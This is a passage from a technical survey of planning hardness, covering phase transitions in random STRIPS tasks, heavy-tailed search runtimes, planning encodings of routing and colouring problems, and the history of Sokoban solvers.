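The hardest formulas lie near the same ratio. Rintanen (2004), in *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning*, reports that all known algorithms need exponential time at 4.27, while many good ones become much faster as the ratio moves away from it in either direction. A solver easily finds a satisfying assignment when there are few clauses, and reaches a contradiction after setting only a few variables when there are many. Near the transition, it may set a large number of variables before it discovers that an early choice was wrong. This evidence covers only the algorithms people have tried, and nobody has proved that an efficient algorithm for these formulas is impossible.

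### Bylander's random tasks

Two years after his hardness proof, Bylander (1996) applied the idea to planning in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Propositional STRIPS Planning*. In one of his models, every action has a fixed number of randomly chosen preconditions and effects. The number of actions corresponds to the number of clauses in SAT but has the opposite effect, since extra clauses remove solutions and extra actions add them. As the number of actions grows, the share of tasks that have a plan rises from almost none to almost all.

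Random graphs behave in a similar way. As one adds edges between randomly chosen nodes, most nodes suddenly join into one connected component at a certain density. In a planning task, the nodes are states, and the corresponding change is that a plan exists from almost any state to almost any other. Rintanen warns that the theorems about random graphs don't carry over directly, because actions lead in one direction only and an action with two effects can't connect states that differ in more than two facts.

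Bylander proved two bounds on the number of actions, both of order n ln g, for tasks with n facts and g goals. When tasks have fewer actions than the first bound, a simple test proves most of them unsolvable by finding a goal that is false at the start and that no action makes true. When tasks have more actions than the second bound, a hill-climbing procedure that never reconsiders a choice finds a plan for most of them.

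A rough calculation shows why the two bounds are far apart. Suppose each action has three preconditions and two effects, and the goal is to reverse the initial value of every fact, so that g = n. A random action produces a given goal with probability 1/n, because its effects include that fact with probability 2/n and set it the right way half the time. With m actions, the expected number of goals that no action produces is about

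n × e^(−m/n),

which falls to 1 when m = n ln n. For 20 facts, that is 60 actions.

Hill-climbing needs many more actions. When one goal is left, it needs an action that produces that goal, whose three preconditions all hold (probability 1/8), and whose other effect does not undo a goal already reached (probability 1/2). On average, 1 in 16 of the actions that produce the goal meets both conditions, so having one available for whichever goal comes last takes about 16 times as many actions, or 960 for 20 facts.

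Neither argument applies between 60 and 960 actions. In general, the gap between Bylander's bounds grows exponentially with the number of preconditions and effects. He did not prove where in the gap tasks change from unsolvable to solvable, or that tasks in the gap are hard. His two simple procedures fail on them, but a better algorithm might succeed. Both results cover most tasks but not all, so a small share of the tasks outside the gap may be as hard as any other.

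### Two repairs to the model

Rintanen hoped to find a fixed ratio of actions to facts at which the transition happens, like the 4.27 clauses per variable in 3-SAT, but Bylander's model has no such ratio. With three actions per fact, a task with 20 facts has on average about one goal that no action produces. A task with 1,000 facts has about 50, and the chance that it has none is negligible. Rintanen proves that for any fixed ratio, the chance that actions exist to produce every goal tends to zero as the number of facts grows. The ratio needed to prevent this rises only logarithmically with the number of facts. He still comes close to calling it a flaw in the model, because goals that no action produces become the main reason why large tasks with few actions have no plan.

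The trouble comes from copying the recipe for random formulas. If no clause mentions a certain variable, the formula is no harder to satisfy. If no action produces a certain goal, the planning task is hopeless. Rintanen therefore compared three ways of generating tasks with n true-or-false facts, which he calls state variables:

- Model B is Bylander's model with a fixed number of preconditions and effects.
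- Model C keeps only those tasks in which, for every variable, at least one action makes it true and at least one makes it false.
- Model A spreads the effects evenly, so that all variables become true in about the same number of actions, and become false in about the same number. With two actions per variable and two effects per action, exactly two actions make each variable true and two make it false.

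Model C still produces many tasks that are unsolvable for uninteresting reasons. For example, the only action that makes p true may require q, while the only action that makes q true requires p. Such loops are common when some variables appear in very few effects, and they are rarer in Model A.

### FF and a SAT-based planner on random tasks

In Rintanen's experiments, every action had three preconditions and two effects, and the goal was to reverse the value of every variable. He varied the number of actions and gave each planner ten minutes per task. He began with tasks of 20 variables, which have 2^20 (about a million) states. These were small enough for a planner exploring all reachable states to find a shortest plan or prove that none exists, usually within two minutes, so he used that planner to pick out the solvable tasks. At the lowest ratios of actions to variables, he had to generate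 up to 50,000 Model A tasks to get a few hundred solvable ones.

He then ran three planners on the solvable tasks. FF is the relaxed-plan search that did well in the competition domains. LPG starts from an incomplete plan and repairs it by local search. SP translates the question of whether a plan with k steps exists into a SAT formula and passes it to a SAT solver, starting with k = 1 and raising k until the solver finds a plan. One step may contain several actions that do not interfere with each other.

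In Model A, solvable tasks begin to appear near two actions per variable, and almost every task is solvable soon after six. In Model C the change is more gradual, and about 1% of tasks are still unsolvable at nine actions per variable. With 20 variables, almost all tasks are therefore solvable at 180 actions, far fewer than the 960 that simple hill climbing needs, by the rough estimate, to solve them reliably.

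Difficulty peaked near 2 actions per variable in Model A and near 2.5 in Model C. FF's average running time peaked at somewhat higher ratios, about 2.7 in Model A and 3 in Model C. Unlike the peak in 3-SAT, neither model's peak was near the point where half the instances are solvable.

With 20 variables, FF solved nearly all the tasks. LPG solved many almost at once but left about 10% unsolved at the hardest ratios. SP did best, exceeding the limit on only two Model A tasks. Rintanen then tested tasks with 40 and 60 variables. In Model A with 40 variables, FF's success rate fell to 4.3% at the hardest ratio and was only about 90% at six actions per variable, where tasks are supposed to be easy.

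These are percentages of the tasks that SP solved. The exhaustive planner was too slow for tasks with 40 variables, and the other three planners have no general way to prove that a task has no plan, so Rintanen could not tell unsolvable tasks from very hard ones. SP probably missed some solvable tasks, in which case FF's true success rate was even lower.

FF's collapse between 20 and 40 variables suggests that its heuristic was giving it little help even at 20. Twenty variables give about a million states, 40 give about 10^12 and 60 give about 10^18. A planner that examines 100,000 states a second can examine 60 million in ten minutes, which is many times the number of states at 20 variables but less than a ten-thousandth of the number at 40. At 20 variables, FF could therefore succeed by brute force whenever its estimates misled it. Rintanen's conference slides contrast these small tasks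 with competition tasks of 2,000 variables and 40,000 actions, which organisers make by adding more parcels and aircraft. Planners often solve the competition tasks, but many have difficulty with random tasks of 20 variables and 40 actions.

He attributes SP's advantage to the inferences a SAT solver makes. For instance, the solver may derive that no plan of the length it is considering can make a certain variable true at step 7. It can then discard every plan that requires this, without visiting the states those plans pass through. FF uses the individual variables only to compute its estimate, and when the estimate is poor, FF has to go through states one by one.

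The random tasks also showed a drawback of designing a planner around benchmarks. FF's restriction to helpful actions saves a lot of time in many competition domains, but HSP, which has no such restriction, did better on larger random tasks. When Rintanen switched the restriction off, FF improved on the easy random tasks and performed as well as HSP.

The difficulty of these tasks, like that of SAT, comes from having to choose among options, not from enormous plans. In the tasks SP solved, average plan length grew only slightly faster than the number of variables. Bylander's translated Turing machines leave the planner no choice, but in a Model A task with 20 variables and 40 actions, each action applies in one-eighth of all states, so a typical state offers about five choices, most of which do not belong to any short plan.

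### Running times without a stable average

A few very slow tasks can distort the averages in these experiments too. With 20 variables, SP's median time was between 0.05 and 0.20 seconds at every ratio, but the two Model A tasks that exceeded the limit, both at 2.1 actions per variable, took 870 and 1,460 seconds. Rintanen had several hundred tasks at each ratio, so counting those two would have added between four and seven seconds to the average. Even without the timeouts, his average for 20 variables is sometimes higher than his average for 40. The median, by contrast, would be the same if those two tasks had taken far longer.

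Distributions like this have heavy tails. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability that a run takes longer than x falls off, for large x, as

c × x^(−α),

where c and α are positive constants. A smaller α means that long runs are more common. If α is 1, a tenfold increase in x cuts the share of longer runs only to a tenth. With a normal distribution, by comparison, a run ten times as long as the average would practically never occur unless running times varied enormously to begin with. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average of a sample keeps jumping upward however many runs one adds.

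*Fat- and Heavy-Tailed Behavior in Satisficing Planning* (Cohen and Beck, 2018) found the same pattern in six competition domains. The experiments used greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. *Empirical Models of Heuristic Search in AI Planning and Neural Sequence Decoding* (Cohen, 2021) calls this the most common algorithm for satisficing planning. One of the domains was NoMystery, where trucks deliver parcels with a limited supply of fuel. A parameter C sets the fuel supply as a multiple of the minimum needed, so at C = 1 the trucks have just enough.

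For each value of C, they generated 1,000 tasks. They also ran the search 1,000 times on a single task, adding random noise of up to 5% to FF's estimates. At C = 1, nearly all runs were long, but none was much longer than the rest. With more fuel, most runs became short while a few became extremely long. At C = 3, some runs on that single task took longer than the longest run at C = 1, although the trucks had three times the fuel they needed. The estimated α at C = 3 was about 0.82, so about 15% of the runs that examine more than 10,000 states examine more than 100,000. The average did not settle within 1,000 runs. The true mean is finite because a planning task has finitely many states, but the tail is too long for a sample of ordinary size to estimate it reliably.

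Cohen and Beck attribute the long runs to rare mistakes. When fuel is scarce, most routes fail, so every search has to work through many of them. Most routes succeed when fuel is plentiful, but a search that wastes too much fuel enters a region of dead ends that it doesn't recognise, and may explore the whole region before backing out.

Another paper by Cohen and Beck, *Local Minima, Heavy Tails, and Search Effort for GBFS*, supports this account with measurements. They recorded the depth of the deepest local minimum each search met, defined as the difference between the lowest estimate inside the minimum and the estimate at the state through which the search left. The number of states examined grew exponentially with this depth. Across the six domains, the correlation between the depth and the logarithm of the number of states was between 0.73 and 0.98. In the 1,000 NoMystery tasks with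 C = 1, the median depth was 9 and the greatest was 14. With C = 2, the median was 0, but the greatest was still 13.

If long runs come from rare bad luck, restarting should help. Cohen and Beck restarted the search with fresh noise after its estimate had risen 16 times, then 24, then 36. This removed much of the tail when C was above 1. At C = 1 it slowed the search, because a new attempt was likely to run into another deep minimum. Mixing in some random choices of state also thinned the tail in the easier tasks, but slowed the median run. A planner that has run for an hour may therefore be working on an easy task, which it would solve in seconds after a small random change.

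### How much the narrow band matters

The random tasks can be seen as good news for planning. If someone picks the number of actions at random from a wide range, most of the resulting tasks will have either too few actions to be solvable or so many that plans are easy to find. The hard tasks lie in a narrow band that shrinks as tasks grow. Cohen and Beck (2017) found in *Problem Difficulty and the Phase Transition in Heuristic Search* that the hardest tasks for greedy search also cluster around the transition from unsolvable to solvable tasks in an abstract model. The same was true of several puzzles and grid navigation, but the sliding-tile puzzle was an exception. *Cost-Based Heuristics and Node Re-Expansions across the Phase Transition* (Cohen and Beck, 2017) showed that unequal action costs also cause extra work almost only near the transition.

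But tasks in a narrow band are rare only if the process that produces them doesn't favor that band. A haulage firm that keeps cutting its fuel budget until deliveries barely succeed, for example, will face tasks with C close to 1 every day.

The evidence that tasks outside the band are easy also has limits. Bylander's test for unsolvable tasks works well in his model because so many of them have a goal that no action achieves, but Models A and C exclude those tasks. Rintanen presumes that most of the remaining unsolvable tasks with very few actions are easy to recognise, but he had no planner that could check this beyond 20 variables. Because of heavy tails, a set of tasks whose median is easy can also include some that take a given search algorithm thousands of times longer.

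FF's failures inside the band do not show that the tasks are intractable, because the 4.3% comparison includes only tasks that SP solved within ten minutes. The result is evidence that FF's methods depend on features that competition domains have and these tasks lack. It remains unknown whether the tasks are hard for every efficient algorithm. Some were difficult for SP, and the analogy with 3-SAT suggests exponential growth, but experiments at three sizes, up to 60 variables, cannot establish it, and nobody has proved average-case hardness for either model.

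The experiment shows that success on the competition domains does not carry over to STRIPS tasks in general, which confirms Rintanen's criticism that the benchmarks are a narrow class. This narrowness would matter less in practice if the tasks people need to solve were in the same class.

### Whether real tasks resemble random ones

Practical tasks often have a good deal of surface structure that random tasks lack, such as ten identical trucks that a planner can treat as interchangeable. Rintanen suggests that planners can remove this structure by reasoning about symmetry and drawing the obvious inferences. If the task is still hard afterwards, the remaining search problem has no further regularities to exploit and may be close to a random task.

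This is a conjecture, and he gives some evidence against it. Some SAT algorithms designed for random formulas, such as survey propagation, are very weak on formulas from practical problems. If the hard core of a practical formula were close to random, one would expect them to do better, at least after some simplification. The planner SP avoids this weakness because it uses a general SAT solver, and it performs about as well on the standard planning benchmarks as planners built for them. SAT-based methods had also succeeded commercially in checking chip designs, which have large state spaces.

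Chip makers supplied SAT researchers with difficult formulas that had not been invented as benchmarks. In his talk, Rintanen asked "Which company is the Intel of planning?" and treated random tasks as a substitute for the problems such a company would supply.

Katz, Lee and Sohrabi (2023), in *Generating SAS+ Planning Tasks of Specified Causal Structure*, tried to bring random tasks closer to designed ones. They object that the models of Bylander and Rintanen give no control over a task's structure. Their generator takes as input a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if some action changes the second and either depends on or changes the first. In a delivery task, arrows run from each truck's position to each parcel's position, because loading a parcel requires the truck to be where the parcel is. No arrows run the other way, because a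 truck can drive anywhere regardless of where the parcels are.

The generator builds random actions in layers, like the layers FF builds to compute a relaxed plan, and discards any action that would add an arrow missing from the given graph. It then chooses goals from the last layer. Every task is therefore solvable in the delete relaxation, though it may have no real plan. This rules out goals that no action adds, which can occur in Bylander's model.

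Katz and colleagues generated two sets of tasks. The first set used simple causal graphs such as chains, trees and stars. For the second, they tried to generate random counterparts of 1,260 tasks from 42 competition domains and succeeded for 1,204, matching each original's causal graph, number of facts and other properties. They gave five optimal planners 30 minutes per task. The table shows the share of tasks for which each planner found an optimal plan or proved that no plan exists.

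| Planner | Competition tasks | Random counterparts | Random tasks with simple graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | 33% | 80% | 48% |
| Planning-PDBs | 33% | 78% | 37% |
| Scorpion | 27% | 81% | 61% |
| SYMBA | 31% | 67% | 24% |
| Search with the LM-cut heuristic | 19% | 73% | 49% |

All five planners did much better on the random counterparts than on the originals, and their order changed. Scorpion came fourth on the competition tasks and first on both random sets, while Planning-PDBs fell from first to third on one random set and fourth on the other. Part of the difference in success rates is due to selection, because the competition tasks came from a collection that its makers had tuned to be hard for current planners, and nobody tuned the counterparts this way. The figures cover only optimal planning, so they don't show how a satisficing planner such as FF or LAMA would do.

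Two tasks with the same causal graph and the same number of facts can evidently differ a great deal in difficulty. How hard a competition task is for a given planner depends partly on the details of the task's actions, which the generator chooses at random. Katz and colleagues conjecture that the ratio of actions to variables at which the phase transition occurs depends on the causal graph. If so, comparing a practical task's ratio with Rintanen's 2 or 2.5 would not show whether the task lies in the hard band.

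One can also keep the structure and control the difficulty by translating a graph problem with a known hard range into a planning task, as Rieffel, Venturelli and colleagues (2014) did in *Parametrized families of hard planning problems from phase transitions*.

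## Planning tasks built from routing, colouring and satisfiability problems

Rieffel and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center wanted to compare planners with a quantum annealer, an early type of quantum computer for optimisation problems. Such machines could hold only small problems, as Hen, Rieffel and Do explain in *Phase Transitions in Planning Problems*, so the group needed planning tasks that are small but hard. They chose two problems that resemble parts of a space mission. In one, a rover must visit every site on a map exactly once. The other is a scheduling problem in which two jobs that need the same instrument cannot share a time slot.

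### Visiting every site once

Suppose there are four sites, A, B, C and D. Roads join B to each of the other three, and another joins C and D. The rover may start anywhere and must visit each site exactly once.

Rieffel and colleagues use an encoding with three facts for each site, "visited", "unvisited" and "open". A site is open if the rover may go there next. "Visited" and "unvisited" are always opposites, but the encoding needs both because STRIPS preconditions and goals can only require facts to be true. At the start, all four sites are unvisited and open.

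| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| visit A | A unvisited, A open | A visited, B open | A unvisited, C open, D open |
| visit B | B unvisited, B open | B visited, A open, C open, D open | B unvisited |
| visit C | C unvisited, C open | C visited, B open, D open | C unvisited, A open |
| visit D | D unvisited, D open | D visited, B open, C open | D unvisited, A open |

The rover cannot go directly from A to C or D because no road leads to them from A. The order A, B, C, D is a valid plan. Any plan that starts at B fails because A's only road leads to B, which the rover cannot visit again. If the rover goes from B to A, it is stuck there, and if it goes to C or D, it can never reach A.

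A task with n sites has n actions and 3n facts, and every plan has exactly n steps. Deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete, and the same problem makes the Mystery domain hard.

In the colouring tasks, the planner gives each vertex of a graph one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The vertices stand for jobs, the edges for conflicts and the colours for time slots. Each pair of vertex and colour has its own action, which the planner can use only if the vertex is uncoloured and none of its neighbours has that colour. A task with n vertices therefore has 3n actions, and every plan uses n of them.

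### Four planners at the phase transition

To generate a map, Rieffel and colleagues included each possible road with the same probability p. Maps with few roads almost never have a route through all the sites, and maps with many roads almost always do. To stay in the transition between the two as n grew, they set

p = (ln n + ln ln n) / n,

which is the known threshold for the closely related problem of finding a closed tour. With 40 sites, this gives each site about five roads. They generated 5,000 tasks for every even size from 16 to 40 sites, 65,000 in all, and stopped each planner after two hours. For colouring they used 1,000 tasks per size, with about 4.5 neighbours per vertex and a limit of three hours.

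They tested FF, LPG and two of Rintanen's SAT-based planners, M and Mp. M chooses variables the way a general SAT solver does, while Mp orders the goals and favours actions that achieve them. They also tried LAMA but left it out of the comparison. Its preparation alone took about 30 seconds on the smallest routing tasks, and FF did much better on the colouring tasks.

The rate α for each planner comes from an exponential curve fitted to its median running times. The paper does not state the base of the exponential, but e^(αn) fits the range of times it plots. If the base is e, doubling the size from n to 2n multiplies the running time by e^(αn).

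| Planner | α, routing | Time factor from 20 to 40 sites | α, colouring | Time factor from 20 to 40 vertices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF | 0.38 | 2,000 | 1.11 | 4 billion |
| LPG | 0.19 | 45 | 0.69 | 1 million |
| M | 0.38 | 2,000 | 0.10 | 7 |
| Mp | 0.64 | 360,000 | 0.54 | 49,000 |

If FF takes one second for 20 sites, it takes about half an hour for 40. Going from 40 to 80 would multiply its time by another four million. The largest factors in the table are extrapolations, because each curve ends where the planner's median reaches the time limit. LPG's rate for routing has a margin of error of 0.139, so the factor of 45 could be anything from 3 to about 700.

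Like Rintanen's hard random tasks, these routing tasks are tiny. They have at most 40 actions, whereas typical competition tasks have thousands or tens of thousands.

The colouring results are more mixed, since M's time grows by only about 10% with each extra vertex. Much of the difficulty for the other planners comes from tasks that have no plan. When Rieffel and colleagues counted only solvable colouring tasks, the median time fell by a factor of about ten for M, a thousand for FF and Mp, and a hundred thousand for LPG. M's growth rate fell to 0.02 and LPG's to 0.04, both with margins of error that include zero, so the data do not establish exponential growth for these two planners on solvable colouring tasks. In routing, leaving out the unsolvable tasks reduced the medians by at most a factor of ten, and the growth remained clear for all four planners.

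### Why relaxed plans give no guidance

In the four-site task, FF has to choose where the rover starts. Whichever site it picks, the shortest relaxed plan visits each of the three remaining sites once. All four choices therefore get an estimate of 3, although the task cannot be solved by starting at B. The estimate misses this because all three other sites are open after the rover visits B, and the relaxation ignores delete effects, so visiting one site never closes another.

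The same thing happens on larger maps. After m visits, the estimate is n − m unless the visited sites cut the rover off from one it still needs. In that case no relaxed plan exists, and FF discards the state. For example, if the rover starts at B and goes on to C, FF detects that the rover can no longer reach A. On a map with 40 sites, FF can take many steps to detect a mistake, because each remaining site may be reachable even though no single route passes through them all.

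In Hoffmann's terms, the obstacle is unrecognised dead ends. There are no local minima or plateaus, because as long as a plan exists, the right next visit lowers the estimate by one. But a wrong visit usually does too. Enforced hill-climbing therefore goes to the first site that isn't cut off and continues until it gets stuck. FF then falls back on its slower search, where two partial routes of the same length get the same estimate. LPG has a slight advantage because it starts from a relaxed plan, which already has the right number of steps, and repairs it.

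Hoffmann and Nebel had already found this weakness when they tested FF on random satisfiability problems. In their encoding, an action gives a variable a value, which makes every clause containing the matching literal true, and the planner cannot change the value afterwards. The goal is to make all clauses true. They used five solvable formulas of each size, with 5 to 30 variables and 4.3 clauses per variable, which is close to the phase transition. FF solved only the small ones and two of the larger ones. Its estimate amounted to the number of variables it still had to set and didn't reflect whether the values chosen so far were compatible. The planners IPP and Blackbox did much better. IPP works out which facts exclude each other and can reject many partial assignments early, while Blackbox passes the problem to a SAT solver.

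### Many near goals or one distant goal

The SAT-based planners struggle with the routing tasks for a different reason. They try plan lengths in increasing order, so on a map with 20 sites they may first have to rule out several shorter lengths. A SAT solver may need an enormous proof to show that 20 visits don't fit into 19 steps, although this is obvious to a person.

Hoffmann, Gomes and Selman (2007), in *Structure and Problem Hardness*, studied when such proofs are long. They defined a task's asymmetry ratio as the largest number of steps any single goal needs on its own, divided by the number needed for all the goals together. They expected a low ratio to make the proof hard. If each goal needs few steps on its own but all of them together need many, achieving one must leave less time for the others, and the solver has many ways to distribute the goals over the available steps.

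One of their examples is a map in which a traveller starts at a junction with five roads. Four lead to villages one step away, and the fifth is seven steps long. In the symmetrical version, the traveller must visit the nearest place on each road. This takes nine steps, because the traveller returns to the junction after every visit but the last. Each goal alone takes one step, so the ratio is 1/9. In the asymmetrical version, the traveller must visit one village and the far end of the long road. This also takes nine steps, but reaching the far end alone takes seven, so the ratio is 7/9.

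For both versions, they asked how hard it is to prove that eight steps are not enough, and how that difficulty changes as the map grows. In the symmetrical version, they showed that every proof of the kind these SAT solvers produce grows exponentially with the number of roads, n. In the asymmetrical version, a solver that picks the right variables needs to try values for only about log₂ n of them, or three when n is 5. The two formulas are almost identical, so their size and general form do not show which version is harder.

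The ratio also predicted the SAT solver's work well in most competition domains. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 50,000 random tasks for each setting and compared groups with the same size and the same shortest plan length but different ratios. In eight of ten domains, the solver nearly always did less work on the group with the higher ratio. It did so in 97% of the comparisons in Driverlog, where trucks need drivers, and 94% in the blocks world, but only 16% in Logistics. In Satellite, the ratio did not vary. On random tasks from Rintanen's Model A, the figure was 40%, so the ratio was of little use there.

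The tasks that Rieffel and colleagues built have very low ratios. The rover can start at any site and the planner can colour any vertex first, so each goal alone takes one action, while the whole plan takes n. In routing, the visits compete for steps as they do on the symmetrical map, which probably explains part of the trouble M and Mp had. In colouring, many actions can share a step, which removes most of this competition, and M was the best planner on those tasks.

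The ratio is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them, because computing it requires the length of a shortest plan. It concerns the proof that no shorter plan exists, so it is less relevant to satisficing planners such as FF, which never construct such a proof. Hoffmann and colleagues also built a domain in which the ratio is misleading.

### Specialised solvers on the same problems

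In a companion paper, *A case study in programming a quantum annealer for hard operational planning* (2014), Rieffel, Venturelli and colleagues expect every method to take exponential time on these tasks because the underlying problems are NP-complete. But NP-completeness concerns worst-case graphs, and these tasks use random ones. There is strong evidence that the random graphs are easy for routing.

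Vandegriend and Culberson wrote a program for the closed-tour version, in which the route must return to its starting point (*The Gn,m Phase Transition is Not Hard for the Hamiltonian Cycle Problem*, 2011, first published in 1998). They ran it on 1.19 million random graphs with 100 to 1,500 sites, at densities on both sides of the transition. It solved all of them, the slowest in less than 11 seconds on a 300 MHz computer.

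The program repeatedly deletes roads that cannot belong to any tour. If a site has only two roads, the tour must use both. If a site has two neighbours that each have only two roads, the tour must use the roads to those neighbours, so the program can delete the site's other roads. Before searching, the program also checks for obvious obstacles, such as a site with fewer than two roads. These checks identified all 549,873 graphs that had no tour. In 98.3% of the others, the program found a tour without undoing a choice.

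Vandegriend and Culberson found some hard graphs with fewer than 100 sites, including one with 50 sites that took nearly 20 minutes. They argue that earlier reports of hardness at the transition came from weaker algorithms and very small graphs. The maps in Rieffel and colleagues' experiments are also small, but rare hard maps would not explain the results, because the planners' median times grew exponentially.

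In *A fast algorithm on average for solving the Hamilton Cycle problem*, Anastos (2021) gave an algorithm that always answers correctly and proved that it solves the closed-tour problem in polynomial time on average on random graphs of any density. The result is asymptotic, so it gives no guarantee for 40 sites. One of its main bounds requires an average of about 5,000 roads per site, which a graph at the transition has only if it has more than 10^2,000 sites. The proof also does not directly cover routes that start and end at different sites. Adding an extra site with roads to all the others turns such a route into a closed tour, but the graph is then no longer random in the required sense. Still, together with the experiments, the theorem makes it likely that the planners' exponential growth on routing tasks comes from their methods and the encoding, and that the maps themselves are easy.

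Random satisfiability seems to be hard for specialised programs too, though only at much larger sizes. FF failed on satisfiable formulas with 30 variables or fewer. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote in 2007 that no SAT solver of the time could prove that a random 1,000-variable formula at the transition was unsatisfiable. These solvers could do so in a few minutes for many formulas from chip verification and planning, even with over 100,000 variables. Random formulas are therefore better candidates than random maps for tasks that are hard for every efficient algorithm, but nobody has proved that they are this hard.

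## Sokoban

Sokoban is harder in the worst case than the NP-complete routing and colouring tasks. It is PSPACE-complete regardless of the language used to describe it, and its shortest plans can be exponentially long. The Airport domain is also PSPACE-hard, but the competition's airports hardly reflected its worst cases, whereas people have spent decades designing Sokoban levels to be difficult.

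Hiroyuki Imabayashi invented Sokoban in 1981, and its name is Japanese for "warehouse worker". A level is a grid of floor squares and walls. The player moves a worker, the pusher, one square at a time, up, down, left or right. When the pusher walks into a box, the box moves one square ahead if that square is free. The pusher cannot pull a box or push two at once. Each level has as many storage squares as boxes, and it is solved when every box is on a storage square, no matter which.

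### Why pushes create dead ends

Some mistakes in Sokoban can't be undone, whereas a truck that drives to the wrong town in a transport problem can usually drive back. A box in a corner can never be moved, because the pusher would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against a long straight wall can slide along it but never leave it, so the level is lost if that wall has no storage square. Two boxes side by side against a wall block each other permanently.

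Other dead ends are harder to spot. For example, two boxes may stand apart against the same wall, which has only one storage square. In the delete relaxation, both boxes can use that square because a square that was once free stays free, so FF's heuristic does not detect the dead end. Larger dead ends can involve every box in the level.

*Sokoban* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 2001) lists further difficulties. A 20 × 20 level can have up to about 10^98 positions, and some positions allow more than 100 different pushes. The boxes also get in each other's way, so a solver often cannot deal with them one at a time. Removing a single box may make a level trivial, but the solution to the easier level may be no help in solving the original.

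### A level that runs a machine

In *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete*, Culberson (1997) proved Sokoban's hardness in much the same way as Bylander did for STRIPS. He showed how to take any machine with a limited tape and any input, and build a level that can be solved exactly when the machine accepts the input.

He builds the level from small devices, arrangements of walls and boxes that the pusher can pass only in certain ways without causing a dead end. One device is a one-way passage. Another is a crossing of two corridors where the pusher can go straight but cannot turn. A third is a gate that closes when the pusher walks through it, and that the pusher can reopen only from a separate side entrance.

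Each tape square has one gate for each symbol, and only the gate for the symbol in that square is open. Suppose the machine is in state q and reads a 1. The pusher enters the section of the level for that square and state and has to leave through the open gate, which then closes, erasing the 1. The route from there depends on q and the symbol, and it leads past the side entrances of the gates for the new symbol and the next state. The pusher opens both gates and walks on to the neighbouring tape square.

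One box starts outside its storage square, in a corridor that the pusher can reach only if the machine accepts. From there the pusher can also close any gates that are still open, which puts their boxes into storage.

The number of moves in the solution is proportional to the length of the input plus the number of steps the machine takes. If the machine is a binary counter, the level therefore needs exponentially many moves, although its size grows only in proportion to the length of the tape. In *An exponential construction for Sokoban*, Potma set out to design small puzzles with exponentially long solutions directly, without simulating a machine.

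### Rolling Stone

Most research on Sokoban programs has used XSokoban, a set of 90 levels designed by people. Junghanns and Schaeffer first tried Blackbox, a general planner that had done well at the 1998 planning competition. It took a few seconds on a trivial level with one box and 90 seconds on a level with two boxes, which can be placed in only 903 ways. They therefore wrote Rolling Stone, a program specifically for Sokoban.

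Rolling Stone looks for solutions with few pushes. It searches all sequences whose estimated length is within a limit, and raises the limit if it finds nothing. To estimate length, it assigns each box to a different storage square so that the total distance is as small as possible. With this estimate alone it solved none of the 90 levels, even after examining a billion positions. Junghanns and Schaeffer then added one technique after another, with a limit of 20 million positions per level, or one to three hours on their computer.

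| Technique added | What it does | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| Position table | avoids searching the same position twice | 5 |
| Move ordering | tries promising pushes first | 4 |
| Dead-end table | looks up dead ends in areas of 4 × 5 squares | 5 |
| Tunnel macros | push a box all the way through a narrow tunnel | 6 |
| Goal macros | take a box from the entrance of a storage area to a square chosen in advance | 17 |
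| Goal cuts | ignore other pushes when a box can go straight into storage | 24 |
| Pattern search | finds small groups of boxes that block each other, and remembers them | 48 |
| Relevance cuts | discourage jumping between unrelated parts of the level | 50 |
| Overestimation | allows estimates that are sometimes too high | 54 |
| Random restarts | abandon a long search and try another order of moves | 57 |

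The largest gains came from knowledge about storage areas and about boxes that block each other. Goal macros cut the search on level 55 from over 20 million positions to 333. Ten times as much computing solved only two more levels, for a total of 59. Junghanns and Schaeffer estimate from the trend in their results that a version with only the position table would have to search at least 10^50 times as many positions to match the full program.

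Some of these techniques, such as goal macros and goal cuts, can miss solutions because they rely on the assumption that storing a box immediately never does harm. The program also took a doctoral student three years to develop, with part-time help from a professor and a summer student.

### Festival

Other programs solved more of the set over time, and Takaken solved 86 of the 90 levels. In 2020, *The FESS Algorithm*, by Shoham and Schaeffer, reported the first program to solve all 90. Programs were conventionally allowed ten minutes per level, or 15 hours for the set. Shoham and Schaeffer's program, an early version of Shoham's solver Festival, took 229 seconds in total and examined about 78,000 positions.

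It describes each position by four numbers, called features:

- how many boxes are in storage, counted in an order that the program works out beforehand by reasoning backwards from the solved level;
- how many separate regions the boxes divide the floor into;
- how many links between rooms the boxes obstruct;
- how many boxes stand in areas that the stored boxes will soon seal off.

The search groups all positions with the same four numbers. It goes through the groups in turn and makes one new move from each, so it pursues several kinds of progress at once. If it can't store another box yet, it still explores positions in which the pusher can reach more of the floor. A program that combined the numbers into one score might rate such a position as worse than the one before it.

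The program treats pushing one box any distance as a single move, called a macro, as long as the pusher touches no other box along the way. The first level takes 97 pushes but only nine macros, three to open up paths and six to store the boxes. Each position allows a great many macros, so the program first tries those recommended by seven rules written for Sokoban, each of which recommends at most one.

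Festival does satisficing planning, and its solutions are about 18% longer than the best known ones. Rolling Stone had a harder task because it was designed to find optimal or nearly optimal solutions. The new features also account for much of Festival's success. With only the first feature, Festival solved 70 levels, while a standard search using the same feature solved 65. Shoham and Schaeffer did not test a standard search with all four features, so it is unclear how much their search method contributed.

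### Solvers that learn

Rolling Stone and Festival depend on what their programmers knew about Sokoban. In *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Feng, Gomes and Selman replaced hand-written rules for discarding moves with a neural network that learns by trial and error, starting with easier tasks. They reported solving, within a day of training, hard levels that other modern solvers could not solve in any reasonable time. The network was trained to solve one particular level, so the training was in effect a long search on that level. In *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (2021), they let the program choose its own practice levels from a pool of varying difficulty, and again reported solving levels far too hard for earlier solvers.

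*Solving Sokoban with Forward-backward Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that trained on 155 beginner levels and then solved 88 of the 90 standard levels. It first searches backwards from the solved level, then uses the result to guide its forward search. Without the backward search, it solved 60.

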